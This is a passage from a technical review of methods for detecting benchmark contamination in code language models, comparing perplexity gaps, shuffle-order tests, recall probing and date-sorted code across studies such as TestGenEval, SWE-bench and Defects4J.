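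Fu and colleagues then took the seen and unseen texts from different domains. Detection appeared to work when the seen texts came from the more predictable domain, but it ranked the texts the wrong way round when the domains were reversed. Under Pythia-6.9B, unseen GitHub code had a mean perplexity of 2.9, while web pages from the model's training data averaged 13.7. A threshold between the two would label the code as seen and the web pages as unseen. Drawing on earlier research as well as their own results, they conclude that six of the eight assumptions can fail under some conditions. The other two are hard to test because of their requirements.

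### Adding fresh comparison code

Li compares the benchmark with two baselines, fresh code and seen code. Fresh code has an E of zero, which removes one unknown from the comparison. The difference between the two baselines estimates how much exposure usually lowers NLL, and this gives a scale for judging the benchmark's gap. The method still assumes that U is the same in the benchmark and both baselines.

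Lesci and colleagues prove that subtracting the average for held-out text gives an unbiased estimate of memorisation if the model's training texts are chosen at random. Benchmark items are not a random selection. Jain and colleagues, for example, chose well-maintained repositories and removed tests that took more than 60 seconds to run. Fresh code also differs from benchmark code in date. One remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the model's cut-off date, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this can't measure memorisation of older texts. Most files in a benchmark like TestGenEval are too old for it. The comparison can also fail if the developer collected data from the texts' source well before the official date.

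Researchers can partly check for a difference in U by training a classifier on the texts, without using any output from the model under test. If the classifier can tell the benchmark from the comparison code, the two differ in some way that might also affect perplexity. In tests by Shihab and colleagues, such a classifier had an AUC of 0.95 when the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and between 0.48 and 0.54 when they came from a random split of one collection. An AUC near 0.5 is some evidence that U is equal, but not proof, since the classifier may miss differences that affect a language model's perplexity.

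Matching also matters for more elaborate methods. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models and found that 201 of 335 results were correct. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several loss-based scores to compare a suspect dataset with an unseen one. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when the two sets came from the same source, but gave false positives when their distributions differed.

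If researchers cannot match U exactly, they can state how large a mismatch they will allow. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this for benchmark accuracy, comparing scores on public questions with scores on newly written versions. For NLL, researchers can assume that U differs by at most r, so that E_bench lies within r of E_comp − gap. For TestGenEval, with E_comp at 0.223 and r at 0.1, E_bench could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

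Rewriting benchmark items does not produce fresh comparison code. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on 100 questions from a maths benchmark. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the original wording and by 19 on rewritten versions that were not in the training data, so comparing the two would reveal only 6 points of the 25-point gain. Renaming the variables in a benchmark's tests could hide contamination in the same way.

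### Subtracting a reference model's gap

Another repair uses a reference model that cannot have seen the benchmark, ideally because its developers trained it before the benchmark existed. The researcher measures the gap in both models and subtracts:

corrected gap = gap in the tested model − gap in the reference model

If the benchmark is harder than the comparison code, both models should have higher perplexity on it, and the subtraction removes the difference. A negative result then suggests that the tested model gained from seeing the benchmark. The comparison code must be new to both models or have helped both equally.

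For benchmarks built from public repositories, the reference model has to be older than the code itself. TestGenEval appeared in 2024, but many of its test files had been on GitHub for years, and a model from 2023 could easily have trained on them. A model old enough not to have seen the files may be much weaker than the tested one, which makes the subtraction less reliable.

To see why, suppose an old model has an NLL of 0.924 on the benchmark tests and 0.627 on the GitHub code, a gap of 0.297. A newer model has 0.693 and 0.470, the figures from TestGenEval, a gap of 0.223. Subtracting the old model's gap from the newer model's gives a corrected gap of −0.074, which looks like contamination. But both of the newer model's figures are 25% lower than the old model's, and a model that had never seen the benchmark would produce the same result if its NLL were 25% lower on all code.

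Lesci and colleagues use a safer form of this correction, called difference-in-differences, which compares saved versions of one model. They measure how much the model's predictions of a batch of text improve after it trains on that batch, then subtract the improvement on held-out text over the same period. This method assumes that predictions of both sets would have improved equally without training on the batch, and that training on the batch had no effect before it took place. These conditions are easier to meet within one training run than between models with different sizes, tokenizers and data.

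Using several reference models would show how much the correction depends on which model is chosen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of maths benchmarks, recommends testing other model families on the same items to separate predictable text from text that one model recalls. However, if all the families trained on the same repositories, the correction would also remove the evidence of contamination. The study also found that models fine-tuned from heavily flagged base models showed almost no recall. This is a concern for TestGenEval because Jain and colleagues may have scored an instruction-tuned model.

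### Comparing orders of the same benchmark

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination without comparison text. They join the benchmark's items in their published order, compute the log-probability of the whole sequence and repeat this with the items shuffled. Both sequences contain the same items, so differences in difficulty between items cancel out. A model that trained on the published file may have learned the order of the items, in which case it will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

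The test requires the benchmark to be exchangeable, which means that every order of its items was equally likely beforehand. If so, a clean model has no reason to favour the published order. Among 99 shuffles and the published order, the published one would have the highest probability only once in 100 times by chance. The false-positive rate is therefore known without any information about U. The p-value is:

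p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the benchmark into sections. They compare the published order with the average shuffle in each section, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This version's false-positive rate is approximate, but the approximation is good with enough sections.

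To test the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, including each test set a known number of times. For the three test sets included once, the t-test gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so it did not detect them. For those included ten times, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In further experiments, reliable detection began at about four copies. Even this test can therefore miss a benchmark that the model has seen only once.

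Oren and colleagues tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest case was Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Its p-value was 0.001, which they considered borderline given how many tests they had run. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks with a threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination in every open model it tested except the base version of Gemma.

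These p-values are valid only if the items in a benchmark are exchangeable, and Fu and colleagues doubt that this holds for coding tasks. If a code benchmark were sorted by repository, for example, neighbouring items would share imports and names, and even an uncontaminated model would assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues recommend that developers shuffle a benchmark before release and say so.

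The test also detects only training on the assembled benchmark. Training on Django's test files in the Django repository does not expose a model to TestGenEval's ordering of them, so the test would miss what is probably the most common route of contamination for such benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe another design with a known false-positive rate, in which authors add a random string to a text before publishing it and later check whether a model assigns that string a higher probability than the alternatives. This design has the same limitation for a benchmark of existing code, because the string would appear in the benchmark's copy of a file but not in the original repository.

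## Benchmarks compared with newer repositories

Jain also worked on a larger study that does use newer code for comparison. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) used nine open models to compare five benchmarks of real software bugs with repositories from 2024. The study found strong evidence that an older model had memorised a Java benchmark. The Python results are harder to interpret, because five of the nine models had a lower NLL on the new code than on SWE-bench tasks.

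### The benchmarks and the new code

The benchmarks are Defects4J and GitBug-Java for Java, BugsInPy and SWE-bench Lite for Python, and BugsC++ for C++. Each pairs bugs from open-source projects with the developers' fixes. Defects4J first appeared in 2014, and Ramos and colleagues used version 1.5, which has 438 bugs. GitBug-Java dates from 2023, and its creators chose recent bugs to reduce contamination. SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. For each bug, Ramos and colleagues scored the whole fixed file. When two files overlapped by more than 85%, they kept only the older one.

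For the fresh code, they collected 1,183 Java and 2,031 Python repositories from 2024, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. They removed files that closely matched code in repositories from 2022 and 2023, then drew 250 files per language at random. Some old code still got through, including files that looked like adaptations of code from as early as 2018. They list 2024 as the cut-off year for six of the nine models, so those models could in principle have trained on some of the new repositories.

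All nine are base models. When a file was too long for a model's context window, Ramos and colleagues moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time. They also measured 5-gram accuracy. At five evenly spaced points in each window, they gave the model the preceding code and checked whether its next five tokens matched the file.

### CodeGen-Multi and Defects4J

The strongest result comes from CodeGen-Multi, a model with 6 billion parameters and a 2022 cut-off date. Its NLL was 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the new Java code, a perplexity gap of −0.70. This means it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 86% on Defects4J and 43% on the new code. Its 5-gram accuracy was 82% on Defects4J and 48% on the new code.

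Ramos and colleagues also gave CodeGen-Multi the beginning of a function from one of the fixed files. It produced the next 12 lines exactly as they appear in the benchmark, including the developers' comments. A general difference in predictability might explain a low NLL, but it explains this result poorly because the wording of a comment is hard to guess from the surrounding code.

The other eight models also had a lower NLL on Defects4J than on the new Java code, by 0.18 to 0.52. Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of comparison code. All nine models also had a lower NLL on GitBug-Java than on the new code, by 0.15 to 0.36, even though GitBug-Java was designed to avoid contamination. Either the models had seen much of GitBug-Java as well, or the new Java files were unusually hard to predict.

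When GitBug-Java is the comparison code, CodeGen-Multi still has a large gap on Defects4J, at −0.43, but the gap for the other models shrinks to between −0.03 and −0.18. These smaller gaps may understate memorisation, since the models could have trained on older versions of the GitBug-Java files. Even so, they show that the Defects4J result for newer models depends largely on using the 250 new Java files as the comparison.

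The 5-gram results also need a point of comparison, because models can reproduce nearly half of such short runs in code they have probably never seen. Average accuracy on the new code across the nine models was 47% for Java and 48% for Python. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites earlier work arguing that short sequences cannot separate memorisation from predictability. Exact matching can also miss memorised text. In one file from FastAPI, a Python web framework, Llama 3.1 70B added a line break after an opening bracket, and the run counted as a failure even though the code was otherwise the same.

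### New Python code was often easier to predict

Ramos and colleagues write that the new repositories had higher NLL than Defects4J, BugsC++, BugsInPy and SWE-bench Lite. The figures in their appendix support this for Java but not for Python. The table below gives those figures for SWE-bench Lite and the new Python code, ordered by perplexity gap.

| Model | NLL, SWE-bench Lite | NLL, new Python | Gap | 5-gram accuracy, SWE-bench Lite | 5-gram accuracy, new Python |
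|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.38 | 0.73 | −0.35 | 65% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 46% | 44% |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 53% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 51% | 53% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.74 | 0.68 | +0.06 | 43% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | +0.08 | 44% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.80 | +0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.12 | 34% | 41% |
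| CodeGemma 7B | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.14 | 48% | 54% |

CodeGen-Multi again stands out. SWE-bench came out in 2023, after this model's cut-off date, but its projects are much older and some of its fixes date from 2017. The model could therefore have trained on the files before they became part of the benchmark.

Five of the other models had positive gaps, and the same five had gaps of 0.04 to 0.13 on BugsInPy. Seven of the nine models had higher 5-gram accuracy on the new Python code than on SWE-bench Lite.

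If the new code is really fresh, then apart from sampling error, these positive gaps mean that the SWE-bench Lite files are harder to predict, whether or not the models have seen them. CodeGemma's gap of 0.14 nats, for example, could arise because the files are 0.14 nats harder and unseen, or because they are 0.34 nats harder and training on them reduced the difference by 0.20.

File length probably doesn't explain the positive gaps. Ramos and colleagues don't mention matching files by length. They list 65,000 lines of new Python code, or about 260 lines per file if the total covers the 250 sampled files. TestGenEval's source files come from the same projects as SWE-bench Lite, and Jain and colleagues report an average length of 782 lines in one place and 1,157 in another. If the SWE-bench Lite files are similarly long, their length should have lowered their NLL relative to the new files,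 so matching lengths would probably widen the gaps.

### What StarCoder2 trained on

For most of these models, nobody outside the companies that built them can check whether the benchmark was in the training data. StarCoder2 is an exception, because its developers trained it on The Stack v2, a public collection of source code. Ramos and colleagues looked up each benchmark's repositories in three versions of The Stack. Version 1.0 has 3 terabytes of permissively licensed code, version 2.0 has 15 terabytes, and version 2.1 leaves out code whose owners opted out.

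| Benchmark | Repositories in v1.0 | Repositories in v2.0 | Repositories in v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Defects4J | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| BugsInPy | 94.1% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| BugsC++ | 60.9% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| GitBug-Java | 61.1% | 42.6% | 38.9% |

StarCoder2 therefore trained on most of the SWE-bench Lite repositories, but its NLL was 0.74 on the benchmark and 0.68 on the new Python code. Anyone who took this positive gap as a sign of a clean benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the model had not trained on those repositories.

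The gap of 0.06 is small. If the standard deviation in each group was 0.3, as assumed earlier for TestGenEval, and each group had 250 files, the margin of error would be about 0.05. The true margin would be wider because the SWE-bench files come from only 12 projects. Still, a gap of zero would be surprising if exposure had a large effect and the two groups were equally hard.

The lookup establishes only that a repository is in The Stack, but contamination depends on whether the fixed version of a particular file is there. The Stack's copy of a repository might predate the fix. This is unlikely for Defects4J. According to *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025), its newest fix is from July 2019, while the data for the original StarCoder run to June 2022. SWE-bench contains more recent fixes, so it needs a closer check.

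In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2 for the fixes themselves and found 78.9% of those in SWE-bench Verified and 71.8% of those in Defects4J. SWE-bench Lite is a different subset from SWE-bench Verified but draws on the same projects, so many of its fixes are probably in The Stack v2 too. The 78.9% rate is far above the 10.6% that Zhou and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified. Zhou and colleagues searched the older StarCoder data for near-duplicates of benchmark items, while Wu and colleagues looked for the fixed code inside project files.

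Wu and colleagues also found every SWE-bench and BugsInPy repository in The Stack v2, including some that Ramos and colleagues missed in their lookup. Neither paper explains the difference, though renamed or copied repositories could account for it.

Once the fixes had been located, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's loss (its NLL) can be used to tell which ones it trained on. For StarCoder2 15B on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.465, slightly worse than guessing. One reason is that many fixes are tiny. One fix in Astropy, an astronomy library, replaces the number `1` with the variable `right` on a single line. If a file has 5,000 tokens and memorisation lowers the NLL of one changed token from 5 to 0, the file's average falls by only 0.001. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements have the same weakness. A model that trained only on the buggy file would also have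 a low NLL on the fixed one.

Loss did better at identifying whole repositories, with an AUC of 0.765 for StarCoder2 15B on the SWE-bench Verified projects. The unseen group was 100 Python repositories created after September 2023, each with at least 500 stars and automated tests. The model tended to have a lower loss on the benchmark's projects, the reverse of what Ramos and colleagues found with StarCoder2 7B. The models differ in size, and the studies may have scored different parts of the repositories. Still, both used popular new Python code as a baseline and got opposite results, so "new and popular" is not a specific enough description of comparison code.

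### Two models with the same training data

According to Ramos and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were trained on the same data. SWE-bench Lite is therefore contaminated for both models or for neither. But the gap is +0.12 for the 8B model and −0.05 for the 70B model, so a rule based on the sign of the gap would classify the benchmark as contaminated for only one of them.

Comparing the two models on each group of files is more informative. Moving from the 8B to the 70B model lowers NLL by 0.22 on SWE-bench Lite, 0.20 on BugsInPy and 0.15 on Defects4J, but by only 0.05 on both the new Python code and the new Java code. Larger models memorise more, as Lesci and colleagues found with the Pythia models, so this pattern would be expected if both models had trained on the benchmark files. It does not prove that they did, because a larger model may also know more about famous projects from their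 documentation, or have more room to improve on difficult code.

This pattern does not fit easily with Ramos and colleagues' conclusion about the newer models. They describe Llama 3.1 as showing limited signs of leakage, mainly because its NLL is fairly even across the benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 70B, the NLL on GitBug-Java is only 1.27 times that on Defects4J, compared with 3.82 times for CodeGen-Multi. They attribute the difference to training budgets, since Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens and CodeGen-Multi on 1 trillion. Llama may well have memorised less of each file, but similar NLLs on several benchmarks could also mean that the model had seen all of them.

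Ramos and colleagues also fitted a regression across the nine models. Each extra billion parameters was associated with a fall of 0.002 in NLL and a rise of 0.1 percentage points in 5-gram accuracy. Each extra trillion training tokens was associated with a fall of 0.014 and a rise of 0.6 points. The researchers take the higher accuracy of larger models as a sign of greater memorisation. But better models should predict all code more accurately, and the regression does not test whether accuracy improves more on benchmark files than on new ones.

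### TestGenEval's perplexity beside new code

Llama 3.1 8B is also the model that Jain and colleagues used for TestGenEval, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Code scored with Llama 3.1 8B | Measured by | NLL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common older GitHub code | Jain and colleagues | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Ten TestGenEval tests | Jain and colleagues | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| New Python files | Ramos and colleagues | 0.73 | 2.08 |
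| SWE-bench Lite files | Ramos and colleagues | 0.85 | 2.34 |

The tests have a gap of +0.22 compared with the older GitHub code and −0.04 compared with the new Python files. By Jain and colleagues' reasoning, the second gap would suggest contamination, because the tests are slightly more predictable than the new files.

Li's rule supports a third reading, that the model has memorised little of the benchmark. The new files supply the clean baseline that the original check lacked, and the tests are much closer to it than to the older code. The TestGenEval paper reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. This reading holds only if the new files are about as hard for the model to predict as unseen test code from the benchmark's projects would be. The SWE-bench Lite figures give reason to doubt that, because files from those projects had an NLL of 0.85 with the same model, so their code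 may be harder than the average new Python file. If unseen tests from those projects would also have had an NLL of 0.85, the observed 0.69 would suggest that exposure had lowered it by 0.16.

The two sets of measurements also differ in several ways:

- **Kind of code.** TestGenEval's items are tests. The SWE-bench Lite items are files that developers changed to fix a bug, and the new Python files are a random selection.
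- **Length.** Jain and colleagues matched their GitHub code to the ten tests, but nobody matched the new Python files to them. If the tests were single functions, their shortness would have raised their NLL relative to 260-line files. If they were whole test files, which average 677 or 943 lines depending on which figure in the paper one uses, length would have lowered it.
- **Model version.** Ramos and colleagues used the base model, while Jain and colleagues may have used the instruction-tuned one.
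- **Sample size.** With a standard deviation of 0.3, ten tests and 250 new files, the 95% interval around the gap of −0.04 would run from −0.23 to 0.15.

Zero is well inside the interval, so these figures don't establish whether the tests are easier or harder than new Python code. They do show that the positive gap in TestGenEval depends on using common older code for the comparison.

### Whether models recall SWE-bench code

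Other researchers have looked for contamination by prompting models for details they may have memorized. OpenAI published such an investigation on 23 February 2026, when it announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the task, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated the answers. For the cases with the strongest evidence, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and staff reviewed the cases before publishing examples.

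All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and part of a sentence about Django making an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and gave the new condition, which also covers a missing password, a detail not in the hint. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and produced the exact change to two patterns that check usernames.

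The Claude example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word, but the fix deleted these lines, and the question had already mentioned what the change was meant to stop. The answer shows that the model remembered the old file, which it could have learned without seeing the benchmark or the fix.

OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so the extent of the contamination is unclear. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three SWE-bench datasets for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged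 problems out of the headline scores.

A model can guess a file path correctly without having memorized it, so these tests also need a baseline. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports a study by Liang and colleagues (2025) in which models gave correct file paths for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 53% for repositories outside the benchmark. A large part of the 76% may therefore reflect how predictable file names are.

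Wu and colleagues tested models on rare words to make correct guesses less likely. They searched each repository for repeated snippets containing a word seldom used elsewhere, gave the model the code up to that word, and counted how often it supplied the word. They set each model's expected success rate using repositories from after its cut-off date. Every closed model they analysed did significantly better than expected on the SWE-bench Verified repositories. The method needs only generated text, so it works when perplexity is unavailable.

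They then removed tasks whose fix was already in the repository at the model's cut-off date. The success rates of the ten best submissions fell by 5% to 12% in relative terms. The leading submission went from 394 of 500 tasks (78.8%) to 130 of 174 (74.7%). On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, success rates fell by more than 20%, but at most 25 such tasks remained. This filtering relies only on dates and repository history, without any evidence that the model remembers the fix. The remaining tasks might also be harder for other reasons.

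The models seem to remember mostly names. When Chen and colleagues changed the repository's names and file paths, three models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. Rewording the bug report lowered them by no more than 2.0 points. Familiar names help an agent find the right file quickly. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, though it submitted the same fix both times.

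Recent results also cast doubt on whether newer models memorise less. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs based on public repositories, then measures the share of 12-token runs in their code that also occur in the original. More than half the runs matched on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 25 for Claude Opus 5, and the highest match for a single task was 98%. Eight other models had no task above 50%. These tasks are not from SWE-bench, but the results suggest that some of the strongest models of 2026 can reproduce long stretches of public code.

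### A later paper's use of the results

Other researchers have cited the findings on newer models as a reason not to worry about contamination. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, present a debugging system that assigns more AI agents to harder bugs, and test it on benchmarks including Defects4J. They accept that Defects4J carries the highest risk of memorisation, but cite Ramos and colleagues for the claim that newer models, specifically the Llama 3 and Mistral families, have a much lower risk and treat established benchmarks much like unseen code.

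The citation does not cover Majdoub and colleagues' best results. On Defects4J, they report fix rates of 32.5% with DeepSeek-V3, 29.8% with Qwen-3, 24.7% with Llama-3 and 22.1% with Mistral, but Ramos and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen-3. Ramos and colleagues also used version 1.5 of Defects4J, which has 438 bugs, while ASAD uses version 3.0.1, which has 854, so at least 416 of the bugs were outside the earlier study.

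The support is weak even for Llama and Mistral. The gap between Defects4J and new Java code was −0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.18 for Mistral 7B. All three also had higher 5-gram accuracy on Defects4J, by 5 to 10 percentage points. Their results on Defects4J seem to resemble results on unseen code only when GitBug-Java is used as the unseen code, but The Stack contains between 39% and 61% of GitBug-Java's repositories, depending on the version. Majdoub and colleagues also attribute the lower risk to larger training budgets, but Ramos and colleagues give no training budget for Mistral.

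Majdoub and colleagues make two further arguments. The first is that models that had memorised the fixes would have near-perfect scores. TestGenEval makes a similar argument from low scores. The second is that ASAD consistently improves on simpler systems. This argument is stronger when both systems use the same model, because any memorised fixes are available to both. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, the fix rate rose from 13.2% with a step-by-step prompt to 32.5% with ASAD. Contamination could still inflate the difference, because ASAD makes repeated attempts, which gives the model more chances to produce a memorised fix.

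## Code sorted by date

The 2024 repositories that Ramos and colleagues used differed from the benchmarks in more than age. A more direct test leaves out benchmarks, sorts ordinary code by year and measures one model's perplexity on each year's code. If exposure lowers perplexity, code from before the model's cut-off date should be easier to predict than similar code from after it. Two studies have tried this and got opposite results.

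In the earlier notation, NLL is U (the level without exposure) minus E (the effect of exposure), and E is zero for unseen code, so:

NLL after − NLL before = (U after − U before) + E before

The difference measures exposure only if U stays the same from year to year. The timing of any change is a partial check on this assumption. An effect of exposure should appear at each model's cut-off date, which varies between models. If the difference changes in the same year for every model, the code itself has probably changed.

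*A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* applied the same idea to pass rates. It found that GPT models' success on programming and maths puzzles from Codeforces and Project Euler varied with the puzzles' release dates and popularity on GitHub. But those puzzles have names and widely shared solutions, unlike most functions in a repository.

### Six years of Python functions

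Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, collected Python functions from 2018 to 2023 and drew 384 at random from each year. They chose 384 because it is enough to estimate a percentage, such as a pass rate, to within five points with 95% confidence, but it gives no particular precision for perplexity. They left out functions inside classes or other functions, and the sampled ones average about 16 lines. Opening tokens are hard to predict and make up a larger share of a short function than of a whole file, so perplexities should be higher than for whole files.

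They tested eight models. StarCoder has the best-documented training data, the first version of The Stack, which they say runs to March 2022. For most of the others, they inferred the cut-off date from release dates or from the data used in fine-tuning. Their table and text sometimes disagree. In the table they give ChatGLM2's cut-off as May 2022, but in the text they assume only that its data predate October 2023.

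To check that functions from different years were comparable, they measured two kinds of complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the decision points in a function, and cognitive complexity also accounts for nesting. Both rose slightly over time and were highest in 2023, while function length stayed about the same. Functions from different years were no more alike than expected of unrelated code.

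That last check cannot rule out copying. If a 2023 function was copied from an older project, the original would be in the training data but is unlikely to be among the 384 functions sampled for an earlier year.

The sampling is a bigger problem. Functions from before April 2022 come from the second version of The Stack, which includes repositories of any popularity. Later ones come only from newly created repositories with more than 50 stars. The source of the code changes almost exactly at StarCoder's cut-off date, so any difference in perplexity could be due to the source or to the cut-off. Cao and colleagues also treat all code from before a model's cut-off date as contaminated. But StarCoder was trained on the first version of The Stack, so its training data may not have included some of the functions they took from the second.

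### Perplexity and its variants

Cao and colleagues compared the years using six scores. One was ordinary perplexity, and another was perplexity after converting the code to lower case. A third, zlib-scaled perplexity, uses the general-purpose compression program zlib:

zlib-scaled perplexity = perplexity ÷ size of the compressed text in bits

Repetitive code compresses well and has low perplexity, whether or not a model has seen it. Dividing perplexity by the compressed size is meant to correct for this, so that a low score indicates code that is more predictable than its repetitiveness explains. But perplexity is based on an average per token, while the compressed size grows with the length of the text. If two functions both have a perplexity of 4, but one compresses to 1,000 bits and the other to 2,000, their scores are 0.004 and 0.002. The longer function looks more familiar only because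 it is longer.

The other three scores were versions of Min-K%, which ignores the easy tokens:

Min-K% = average of ln p over the k% of tokens with the lowest p

The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, and a seen text contains fewer. For the five-token line used earlier to explain perplexity, Min-20% would use only the division sign, which has a probability of 0.25, and give −1.386. Cao and colleagues set k at 5, 10 and 20. They say that lower scores indicate more familiar text for all six measures, so they presumably reversed the sign of this one.

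None of the six scores clearly separated code written before the cut-off date from code written after it. StarCoder's mean perplexity was lowest on the 2023 functions, at 3.37, and highest on functions from CoderEval, a benchmark released in January 2023, at 5.17. For lower-cased code, the means ranged from 4.06 for the 2023 functions to 6.41. All six scores were lower for the 2023 functions than for the other groups, the opposite of what exposure during training would produce. Cao and colleagues report that the other models gave similar results.

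By their reckoning, StarCoder had seen neither the 2023 functions nor CoderEval. The difference between 3.37 and 5.17 is about 0.43 nats, nearly twice TestGenEval's gap, so two sets of supposedly fresh Python code can differ by more than the gap that Jain and colleagues used as evidence. (CoderEval's code may be older than its release date, as SWE-bench's is. But if StarCoder had seen it, its high perplexity would be even harder to explain by exposure.)

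### Completing the last statement

Cao and colleagues also removed the last statement of each function and asked the models to supply it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the original exactly, with some leeway for print statements. The table gives the percentage correct at the first attempt and the cut-off dates listed in their paper.

| Model | Cut-off date | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | After October 2023 |
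|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sep 2021 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| StarCoder | Mar 2022 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 |
| ChatGLM2 | May 2022 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Code Llama Instruct 7B | Jan 2023 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| WizardCoder | Mar 2023 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| StarChat | Apr 2023 | 37.2 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
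| GitHub Copilot | Apr 2023 | 48.4 | 53.4 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| Phind Code Llama 34B | Aug 2023 | 41.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 46.4 |

All eight models did better on code from after October 2023, which should be new to them, than on code from any year between 2018 and 2022. The improvement is less certain than this agreement suggests, because the models all completed the same functions, and a sample that happened to be easy could have raised all their scores. For StarCoder, the rise from 30.7% on code from 2018 to 33.9% on code from after October 2023 has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +10 points, assuming 384 functions in each group.

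Comparing models with different cut-off dates is a better test. If exposure helped, the models with later cut-off dates should have gained more between 2021 and 2023. But the three with the earliest dates gained 1.3 to 4.7 points, while the other five ranged from a loss of 5.5 to a gain of 0.8. The sampling error is large, and StarChat and WizardCoder are versions of StarCoder whose later dates come from fine-tuning data. Still, the results show no apparent effect of the cut-off date. The dip in 2022 also affected models with cut-off dates in 2023, so it is probably due to that year's functions.

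### Rewritten versions of old code

Rewriting old functions might make them unfamiliar again. Cao and colleagues tried five automatic rewrites on the 2021 sample: reversing if-conditions and swapping the branches, converting loops between `for` and `while`, replacing variable names with synonyms, adding unused parameters, and adding decorators (lines above a Python function that modify its behaviour) to measure running time and memory use.

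Perplexity changed only slightly. Renaming and decorators changed it most, but not by enough to distinguish the rewritten code from the original. Completion scores changed more. For all eight models, decorators lowered them by 1.9 to 15.9 points and converting loops raised them by 1.7 to 11.4 points. Cao and colleagues write that renaming lowers scores, but in their table scores rise for four models, fall for three and stay the same for one.

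The gain from converting loops may be an artefact. The loop group was more complex than the original sample, which suggests that it contained only functions with loops. If so, the comparison is partly between different functions. The losses from decorators do not show that the models had memorised the originals, because unfamiliar lines at the top could make any function harder to complete. Cao and colleagues could have tested this by adding the same decorators to functions from after the cut-off dates. Chen and colleagues included a similar control when they disguised repositories.

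### Seventy-five projects followed over time

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*. Li also devised the two baselines. The team followed 75 popular GitHub projects from 2017 to 2023 and each month collected files that were new or had changed by more than half. Because the projects stayed the same, the comparison avoids the change of source in Cao and colleagues' sample.

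The study measured compression rate, which is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A model's token probabilities determine how far an ideal program could compress a text, so this is NLL measured per byte instead of per token, and lower is better. All 14 models had a higher rate on code from 2023 than on code from 2017 to 2022, with increases ranging from 0.06 percentage points for Yi-6B to 0.49 for Code Llama 7B. The rate for gzip, an ordinary compression program with no training data, fell from about 17.9% to 16.2% on the 2023 code. The newer code was therefore more repetitive, but the models predicted it less well.

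Comparing two generations of Meta's Llama models makes exposure a more plausible cause. The first generation's training data ends in about 2020 and the second's in September 2022. The table shows how many percentage points higher the compression rate was on 2023 code than on older code.

| Size | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 13B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 65B and 70B | 0.45 | 0.27 |

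The models with older data lost more at every size, and larger models lost more than smaller ones, as expected if they had memorised more. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on more code, provides a third comparison. The extra training lowered the 7B model's compression rate by about 31% on code from 2017 to 2022, but by only 22% on code from 2023.

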